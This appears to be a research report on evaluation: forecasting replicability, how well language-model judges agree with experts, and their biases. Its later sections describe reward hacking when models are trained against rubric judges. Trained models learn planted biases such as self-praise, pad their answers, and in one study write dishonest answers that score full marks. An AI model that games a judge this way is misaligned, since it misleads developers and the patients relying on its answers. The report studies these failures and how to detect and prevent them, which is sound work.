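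The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS, using the best-performing measure for each. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives lower median accuracies of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains 38 ways of combining the group members' judgements, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck.

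Participants assessed thousands of papers, but only 37 replications were available to check their accuracy. With 37 replications, a success rate of 68% has a 95% interval of about 52% to 80%. Both methods also had a median AUC of 0.76, which means participants had about a 76% chance of giving a higher score to a claim that replicated than to one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other studies find moderate skill. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, that outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey answers. The interval for the survey correlation included zero. They conclude that running a replication is "much more informative".

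The evidence is less clear on how much expertise helps. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to judge whether 27 findings would replicate, and they were right 58% of the time. That is below the SCORE figures, but those were for different findings. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants on Covid-19 research and found no significant difference in accuracy.

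SCORE's three automated systems predicted replication less well than the human experts did. Their developers designed them to predict the experts' assessments, which were available for far more claims than replication results were. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

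### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) also tested automated prediction. Teams received hundreds of past replication results to learn from, then a new list of claims with details such as the effect size and p-value. They estimated each claim's probability of replicating without seeing the outcome. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a useful system has to score lower than that.

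| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap between top and bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

The last column compares replication rates for the claims that teams scored highest and lowest. In round two, about 78% of the top fifth and 33% of the bottom fifth replicated. In round three, the figures were 61% and 29%. All the results use each team's best-scoring model, so they somewhat overstate how well the teams predicted replication.

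In round one, every team beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which is easy because random numbers score 0.33 on average. Scores improved in round two, after the organisers released the outcomes from round one. Both rounds used claims from SCORE, so teams could learn from very similar cases. The claims in round three came from a different project, on health behaviour.

### Splitting the Brier score

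To see what went wrong in round three, we can split the Brier score into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. Group the claims by the probability that the forecaster gave them. In group k, let f be the stated probability, o the share that replicated and w the group's share of all claims. Let r be the share of all claims that replicated. Then:

Brier score = r(1 − r) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − r)² + Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

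The first term, uncertainty, is highest when half the claims replicate. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster sorts claims into groups with different replication rates, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, calibration error, is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed replication rates.

Suppose half of 100 claims replicate. A forecaster gives 70% to fifty of them, of which 35 replicate, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 replicate. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.04 and calibration error is 0, for a score of 0.21. If the forecaster had sorted the claims the same way but said 90% and 10%, this overconfidence would have added a calibration error of 0.04, cancelling the gain from sorting the claims and raising the score to 0.25.

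According to the Center for Open Science, uncertainty was nearly the same in all three rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249), so the claims in round three weren't harder by that measure. The Center thinks poorer calibration may have contributed more to the decline than the modest loss of resolution. Teams may have expected a replication rate like those of earlier rounds, about ten percentage points higher than the actual 46%. The highest scores were also much too confident.

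A rough calculation suggests that the loss of resolution also mattered, because it left teams less room for calibration errors. If replication rates rose evenly from the bottom fifth to the top fifth, resolution was about 0.0002 in round one, 0.025 in round two and 0.013 in round three. A perfectly calibrated team would then have scored about 0.249, 0.222 and 0.236. In round one, almost any calibration error would have pushed a team above 0.25. In round three, setting every probability ten percentage points too high would have raised the score by 0.01 to 0.246. That is close enough to 0.25 to explain why only about half of the teams scored below it.

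Some of the decline may be due to chance. With 41 claims, the observed replication rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a rate of 46% could easily occur even if the underlying rate was 54%. If a team typically gave probabilities of 40% or 60%, its Brier score would have a standard error of about 0.015, which is more than the difference between 0.236 and 0.25.

Before round three, the Center for Open Science set a target for automated prediction to become a viable way to evaluate research: a score consistently below 0.20. By the same rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated team would need a gap of about 63 points between its top and bottom fifths to reach 0.20, and the gap in round two was 45 points.

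### When to rely on a panel's verdict

Panels are most useful for judging what they can see. A reader can often tell that a sample is too small or that a comparison is missing, and a funder who can pay for only a few replications could reasonably use such judgements to decide which studies to replicate. But a panel can't see how an untested method will perform. If its members assume the method will work, their scores will depend more on how ambitious and convincing the proposal sounds.

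This may be why the reviewers overrated the AI proposals and the NLP experts were too impressed by complicated mathematics. Language models can produce many polished proposals, so the problem could grow as more people use these models. But the execution study doesn't isolate the effect of good writing, because its human and AI ideas also differed in substance. A direct test would give reviewers plain and polished versions of the same ideas and compare their scores with the results of carrying out those ideas.

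In the meantime, organisers could ask reviewers to judge separately the probability that an idea will work and how valuable it would be if it did. Likewise, the hospital could immediately correct any omissions the cardiologists find in its blood pressure report, but record their probability that drug B will prevent more strokes and score it when the trial ends.

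## How well language-model judges match experts

Few developers can pay doctors or lawyers to read thousands of answers, so many large tests of open-ended work use a language-model judge instead. Researchers check these judges by having them grade work that experts have also graded. Good judges agree with an expert about as often as a second expert does. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because two experts often disagree and a judge can repeat the same mistake across thousands of answers.

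### Medical answers

HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Newer judges don't do clearly better on these labels. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a family of medical models, reports 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five judges on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts while building an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The table adds two programs that always give the same answer, and a last column that averages the two before it:

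| Judge | Agreement with physicians' consensus | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
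| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% |
| Always "not met" | 14.8% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

A program that marks every criterion as met, without reading anything, agrees with the physicians 13 percentage points more often than GPT-5 does, because the physicians marked criteria as met 85% of the time. When "met" and "not met" verdicts count equally, GPT-5 ties for first place. It tells good replies from bad ones about as well as the other models do, but it is much stricter than the physicians. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because it marked criteria as met about as often as the physicians did.

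*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, is the most recent comparison. It tested five models in nine configurations on 997 criteria. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had the highest macro-F1 with its reasoning switched off. It scored 0.851, compared with 0.850 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.847 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The macro-F1 between two physicians was only 0.756.

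The scores on which all nine configurations seem to beat the physicians aren't directly comparable. The researchers compared the judges with final labels, after a group that included physicians had settled the disagreements, but compared each physician with the other's original verdicts. Against the final labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly better than any judge, though those figures are too favourable to the physicians because the final labels started from their own verdicts. When Hisada and colleagues ran judges in English on 52 cases with HealthBench's original labels, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728.

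A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *ClinConsensus*, a GPT-5.1 judge averaged 0.759 against two groups of physicians, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777. The benchmark's own judge model reached 0.826. One likely reason is that most of these models interpret the replies well enough but differ in how strictly they apply a criterion, and a more capable model won't necessarily be as strict as a physician.

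### Professional and research work

GDPval's judge, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the judge often couldn't grade or was likely to grade unreliably. Some needed internet access, for example, or software that the judge couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the judge a full substitute for experts. They still call it experimental in their 2026 conference poster, which gives no results for a newer judge.

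Better models were clearly more accurate judges in PaperBench, where the judge has to find the relevant code and work out whether it does what the paper describes. Starace and colleagues graded replications of five papers by hand and compared several judges with those grades. Random verdicts had an F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o mini 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84. The team used o3-mini for their main results. Current models would probably do better, since all of these date from 2024 or early 2025. The test doesn't include a score for a second human grader, but its developers say that their judge is less accurate than an expert.

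A judge's accuracy also depends on the grading method. In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five methods with five language models on four benchmarks that experts had graded. The simplest method, which gives the judge a single rubric, worked best, cutting the average gap between the judge's marks and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse. Graders can agree with each other and still be far from an expert's mark, so the greater agreement that the Google study found with narrower questions may not mean more accurate grading.

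In several cases the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using language-model judges to replace or support non-expert graders, but they still treat expert grading as the gold standard.

Judges do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, had a language model check a data-analysis system's answers to 153 numerical questions. The model recognised 97% of the answers that people had marked as correct, and none of the 70 answers checked for false passes was wrong. Most of the difficulty in open-ended grading therefore seems to come from deciding what counts as good, which is already settled when a question has a correct numerical answer.

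### What 71% agreement means for accuracy

GDPval's judge was only five percentage points behind the experts, but that small gap can hide a much larger difference in accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a true answer, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability p, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p ≈ 0.82

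A majority of three experts is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

If the judge is right with probability q and agrees with a single expert 66% of the time, then:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.66, so q ≈ 0.75

The judge is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 18% for a single expert and 8% for a panel of three. Replacing a three-person panel with this judge would roughly triple the number of wrong verdicts.

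By the same calculation, a judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. A perfect judge would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, because the expert is wrong the other 18%. A judge that agreed with single experts 75% of the time would exceed the experts' 71% agreement with each other, but it would be right only 89% of the time, less often than the panel. So a judge that "exceeds human agreement" may still be a poor replacement for a panel.

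These results depend heavily on the assumptions, including that every case is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 42% of cases are so clear that all experts agree, and the other 58% are toss-ups. Experts would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), but adding more experts wouldn't help with the toss-ups. The judge's 66% would then mean that it contradicts unanimous experts in about 12% of the clear cases. Researchers can check for this by reporting the judge's agreement separately for cases in which the experts agreed, as Ren did.

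Experts may also make the same mistakes as each other. If they all overrate attractive slides, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a judge that overrates the same slides will seem more accurate than it is.

The most important assumption is that when two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. Suppose instead that in every comparison 82% of experts would prefer one piece of work and 18% the other, and that nobody is mistaken. Two experts would still agree about 70% of the time. The 92% would be the chance that a majority vote of three experts matches what most experts prefer, and the 75% would be how often the judge does. A client who shared the minority's priorities could reasonably ignore both figures. In GDPval, where experts weigh layout against accuracy, some disagreement probably reflects different priorities, so "right 75% of the time" is best read as an illustration.

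### Random errors and shared bias

A judge may give different verdicts on the same work because its output is partly random. *Into the Unknown* (Lee et al.) measured this by having two judges grade each of 52 AI-written research papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

Claude was more consistent than Astra on individual conditions. It gave the same verdict in all four runs for 93% to 95% of them, compared with 88% to 90% for Astra. But a paper must meet every condition to pass, so one changed verdict can change the result. If a paper had 20 decisive conditions, each with an independent 95% chance of getting the same verdict in every run, all 20 would stay the same 36% of the time. Astra's changed verdicts were more often on papers that had already failed for another reason.

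Repeating the grading and taking a majority reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict. All nine configurations that Hisada and colleagues tested gave lower scores than the physicians' final labels. On a scale where 1 is full marks, the average shortfall ranged from 0.05 for the best configuration to 0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Mixing suppliers wouldn't have solved the problem, because the models came from four companies and averaging all nine configurations would still have left scores about 0.13 too low.

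If a judge's bias is b and its random errors have a standard deviation of s, the typical error in its average score over n replies is:

√(b² + s² / n)

With a bias of 0.13 and random errors of 0.15, the typical error is 0.20 for one reply and 0.13 for the average of 100, and it would still be 0.13 for a million. A large test can therefore give a precise score that is wrong by more than the difference between competing models.

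The bias isn't always towards strictness. In Ren's test the larger open models were too generous, and *MeditronFO* found that the same model's HealthBench score depended greatly on who graded it:

| Judge grading gpt-oss-120b | All of HealthBench | Hard questions | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

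The first row comes from OpenAI's own run of the model, but differences in the answers probably don't explain the gap, since even OpenAI's run with the most reasoning scored only 57.6 overall. Gemma grades more leniently than GPT-4.1 on the full test and more strictly on the consensus criteria, so subtracting a fixed number from Gemma's scores wouldn't make them comparable with GPT-4.1's.

### Length and style

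Longer answers tend to score higher, and some of them are better. Hisada and colleagues tested two versions of a small Japanese model. The newer version's answers had a median length of 1,060 characters, compared with 4,434 for the older version with reasoning switched on. The newer version scored 0.14 lower overall and met 25 percentage points fewer of the criteria for completeness. The researchers think brevity probably explains the drop. But short answers do leave things out, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from bias in the judge.

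A better test changes the length without changing the content. Remeli and Hardt did this by adding repetition to answers, which more than halved the answers' chance of winning with the judge they used. Repetition is the most obvious form of padding, though, and padding that looks like extra analysis might raise that chance.

Agreement with experts can't rule out a length bias in a language-model judge, because the experts may have the same bias. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to favour longer answers. A judge with this preference would agree with them more often, and a developer who looked only at agreement would count that as an improvement.

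### Judging models from the same company

GDPval's judge agreed less with experts when it graded capable OpenAI models. Part of this is expected, because experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work. But the judge came closest to matching the experts' level of agreement when it graded other companies' models, which the difficulty of grading strong work wouldn't explain alone. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Lower agreement doesn't show which way the judge erred, so it suggests favouritism but isn't direct evidence of it.

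Favouritism is hard to detect from a judge's scores alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave gpt-oss-120b, also an OpenAI model, the lowest overall score of the three judges, 16 points below Qwen's. But GPT-4.1 could still favour OpenAI models if it is even stricter with other companies' models. We need expert grades for both groups to check. Suppose a judge gives its own company's model 62 and a rival 50, while physicians give them 55 and 52. The judge overrates its own company's model by 7 points and underrates the rival by 2, giving its own company's model a 9-point advantage.

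*Into the Unknown* does not establish whether GPT-6 Astra, which both graded the papers and came first, graded its own papers more leniently. Lee and colleagues checked Astra's verdicts against the scientists' comments only on papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge can't reliably catch a false statement that it would also make. In an audit for *MeditronFO*, a clinician reviewed 60 model-written training items and found factual errors in six. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each flagged three of those six, and two of the four items with unsafe recommendations. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the misses are a serious warning for anyone who wants to use a judge as a safety check.

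Asking the judge again often won't help. The same project had gpt-oss-120b answer about 194,000 medical multiple-choice questions eight times each. It never gave the official answer on 8.4% of the questions, and on 6.6% of all questions it gave the same unofficial answer every time. Some official answers are probably wrong, but most of these repeated answers are unlikely to be random slips. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the same unofficial answer every time on 4.3% of the questions.

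The harm from this depends on how often the judge and the model it grades are wrong about the same facts. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of the facts in a set of reports. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same fact only 1% of the time. If the judge shares half of the other model's mistakes, the figure is 5%, so up to five times as many errors could get through. Models trained on much of the same text probably share mistakes, and a judge's average agreement with experts doesn't show how many.

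### What a judge must show before it replaces experts

A judge needs the least accuracy when a developer only wants to rank systems. Suppose a judge is right 83% of the time, both on criteria a system meets and on criteria it doesn't. A system that meets 20% of the criteria would score 30% (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17), and one that meets 40% would score 43%. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13, so the developer needs roughly twice as many criteria to detect it.

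This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every system. Before relying on its rankings, a developer should check that experts rank the systems in the same order, including systems that are close in quality, write at different lengths or come from the company that made the judge. Hisada and colleagues decided in advance to also report a model's rank under a second judge whenever the same company had developed both the model and the first judge.

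The same example shows that a judge can rank systems correctly and still get their absolute scores wrong. If it gives a system a score of 30% when the true rate is 20%, a hospital would overestimate how often the system gives complete advice. The hospital needs to know how often the judge accepts incomplete advice and how often it rejects complete advice, measured on the same kind of work at a similar level of quality. With enough expert grades, it could estimate both error rates and correct the score.

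The rule for accepting a judge also matters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts its judge if the judge's macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of three senior physicians' scores, or if the 95% interval around the judge's score includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. Hisada and colleagues used a safer rule to choose between judges. They counted a judge as good enough only if the interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.03 against the best judge, so a small sample made it harder to pass.

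A judge must be most accurate when it decides whether to approve a single piece of work, because its errors can't cancel out as they can in an average over many pieces. A hospital that wants a judge to approve reports on drug B needs to know how often the judge would miss a dangerous error. If these are rare, the judge could agree with experts on most reports and still miss many of the dangerous errors. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1% of them, the hospital would have to test it on a sample of about 300 reports with dangerous errors, and the judge would have to catch every one.

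A judge that falls short of this could still reduce the experts' workload. In the *MeditronFO* audit, a strict screen based on Gemini's scores flagged 9 of the 10 items that the clinician had rejected, but also 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. If the screen worked equally well on 1,000 hospital reports, 50 of them unusable, it would flag 45 unusable reports and 323 sound ones. Cardiologists would have 368 reports to read instead of 1,000, and the screen would miss five unusable ones. But because the audit had only ten rejected items, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, in which case the screen would miss 20.

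## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Two judges that agree with experts almost equally well can have very different effects when developers train a model on their scores. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two judges on 3,220 medical criteria that experts had also graded. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 76.3, and the stronger gpt-oss-120b reached 80.2. When the researchers trained copies of the same model with each judge, the copy trained with GPT-4o-mini kept getting higher marks from its judge long after its answers had stopped improving. A developer who saw only the macro-F1 figures might reasonably have chosen GPT-4o-mini, because it is much cheaper to run.

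This is reward hacking, which means raising the score that training rewards without improving what the score was meant to measure.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise, or random error in the judge's scores, slows learning, but a model can't exploit it to raise its average score, because no way of writing makes random errors favourable. Bias is credit the judge reliably gives for something that doesn't improve the answer, such as a confident tone. A model can change how it writes to earn more of that credit without helping the reader.

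This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the judge, because training reinforces whatever the higher-scoring answers contain. Suppose a judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the score of any blood pressure report that contains the phrase "after careful review of all the evidence", and 1% of reports contain it before training. The mistake raises the average score by only 0.002, so a comparison with cardiologists' grades would almost certainly not reveal it. If training spreads the phrase to 90% of reports, the mistake raises the average by 0.18.

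Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a set format. The researchers recorded the score with and without the bonus to see when the two diverged. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Ordinary training on medical questions raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

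The model started exploiting some biases much sooner than others. When the judge rewarded self-praise, the odds of self-praise in the first 60 training steps were about half as high among good answers as among the rest, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting the bonus. In the other four runs with hacking, the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began between steps 68 and 301. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for biases that nobody planted, a model will quickly exploit a judge that overrates length, because fuller answers are often both longer and better.

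Once the model had found a bias, how fast the feature spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the set format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The set format spread slowly, while each of the other features gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

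Mahmoud and colleagues studied mistakes that judges make without any planted bias. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on medical or science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one copy and gpt-oss-120b judged another, with all other settings the same. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had matched the majority of the reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b had matched it on 92% in both subjects.

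The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, it graded the current model's answers to 300 test prompts per subject.

The researchers then measured how much of the model's latest progress was false. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is:

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

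For example, suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for the blood pressure report:

| Criterion | Weight | Panel models that reject it | Counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 5 | 0 | No |
| Warns about kidney disease | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Compares the side effects of both drugs | 2 | 2 | No |

The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The judge was probably also wrong about the side effects, since two of the three panel models rejected that criterion, but the measure counts only unanimous rejections. The measure is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the problem.

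| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

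The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise without the answers getting worse, as it would if the judge kept making mistakes at the same pace while real improvements ran out. Other measurements suggest a modest decline. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it reached 31.6 by step 450. The researchers ran each setting only once, so luck may have affected the size of these differences. Even the model trained with the weak judge scored higher on both measures than it had before training.

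### Three ways to earn false credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models compare the training judge's explanation with the panel's in each case and sort the mistakes into three types:

- Partial answers (36%). The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A report might get credit for "states the dose and how often to take it" when it states only the dose.
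- Unstated content (35%). The judge credits something that the answer only implies. A report that recommends drug B might get credit for explaining why, though it gives no reason.
- Loose matches (29%). The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one. A report might get credit for warning about kidney disease because it mentions kidneys.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. So the model seems to have learned to write more answers of the kinds that judges already misgrade, rather than discovering exotic tricks. Rubric writers might therefore reduce hacking by splitting compound criteria and spelling out what counts, though the study didn't test this.

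### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applied every criterion correctly could still reward worse answers if the rubric were incomplete. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained by the strong judge. When the three panel models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When they graded without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

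| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9% for errors or other faults it should avoid. It is easier to list ten facts that belong in a report on drug B than to list every way the report could mislead someone. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers went from including 28% of the required content to 43%, while their score for avoiding faults fell slightly. The proportion of claims that were false had almost no relationship with the rubric score. The answers contained more false claims mostly because they contained more claims, but a patient who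 acts on one of the additional false claims is still worse off.

Part of this result depends on what the researchers asked the graders to value. They told graders working without a rubric to consider conciseness as a separate quality and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A doctor might give more weight to completeness. On HealthBench questions, where training lengthened the answers less, the graders preferred the original model on only 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by just 0.24.

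All of these graders were language models, so we can't say which set of answers is better for patients until physicians compare them. The problem isn't confined to weak judges, though, because the same three models reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the decline in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

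### Noticing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the answers stop improving. The training judge's score won't show when that happens, but the developer can find out by regularly scoring the answers with a stronger judge, if it can afford to.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log, which contains the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model may have found, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began to spread. In the six runs where the model had exploited planted biases, the best version of the agent dated the start of hacking within the researchers' own range four times and missed that range by five and six steps in the other two. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

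The accuracy is impressive, but each run had one planted bias that was fairly easy to describe. Real biases are mixed together and may change gradually. The comparison also covered only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This check can't detect a bad rubric, because its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric.

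### Changing the rubric during training

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if the criterion earns a reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt faced the same criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, regularly graded answers to separate test questions with the full rubrics. For a model with eight billion parameters, Claude's scores were:

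| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria raised scores late in training by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points for the full rubric. The peak scores were nearly the same, so a developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have done better than one who left out half the criteria and trained to the end. Leaving out criteria is most useful for a developer who can't tell when the score has peaked, and it needs no additional grading.

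Rubrics often reward the same thing several times, which makes randomly leaving out criteria less effective. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups, which would reduce the 87.5% in this example to 50%. But leaving out criteria can't add a penalty that the rubric never contained, so this remedy does little about incomplete rubrics.

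### Attacking a rubric before a model does

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. That answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

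Qin and colleagues had a model write a rubric for each of 150 questions. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 separately checked its own answer against a list of claims that the evidence did and didn't allow. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% of questions when Opus 5 also wrote the rubrics, and on 26% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them. When the researchers added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on 45 especially hard questions fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The improvements for two other models were smaller and less certain.

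Rubrics that followed the list of allowed claims had no failures on the 45 hard questions, but this is less impressive because the same list determined which answers counted as dishonest. The measured rates also depend heavily on the checker. For one set of rubrics, answers and scores, switching the checker from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the rate from 33% to 76%. A developer can use such a test to find bad criteria but shouldn't treat the percentage as a measure of safety. The study also didn't train a model, and its attacker could read the rubric, which a model in training usually can't.

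Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair the rubric itself in *Rubric Armor*. A single language model, working in separate steps, writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion, confirms the flaw and revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

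The researchers checked how often the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, using pairs from existing tests. The rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their advantage remained after adjustments for length and style, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Direct evidence would require tracking an outside score throughout training, as the dropout study did, preferably a score given by people.

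### An agent that experts also preferred

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, published in August 2026, gives a more encouraging example. It describes Faraday, an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model and trained to reproduce figures from published papers in a set of 310 tasks called Replica. For each task, Faraday received a paper with one results figure blacked out, and had an hour and part of a graphics processor to reproduce it. It could delegate programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran the much larger GPT-5.5.

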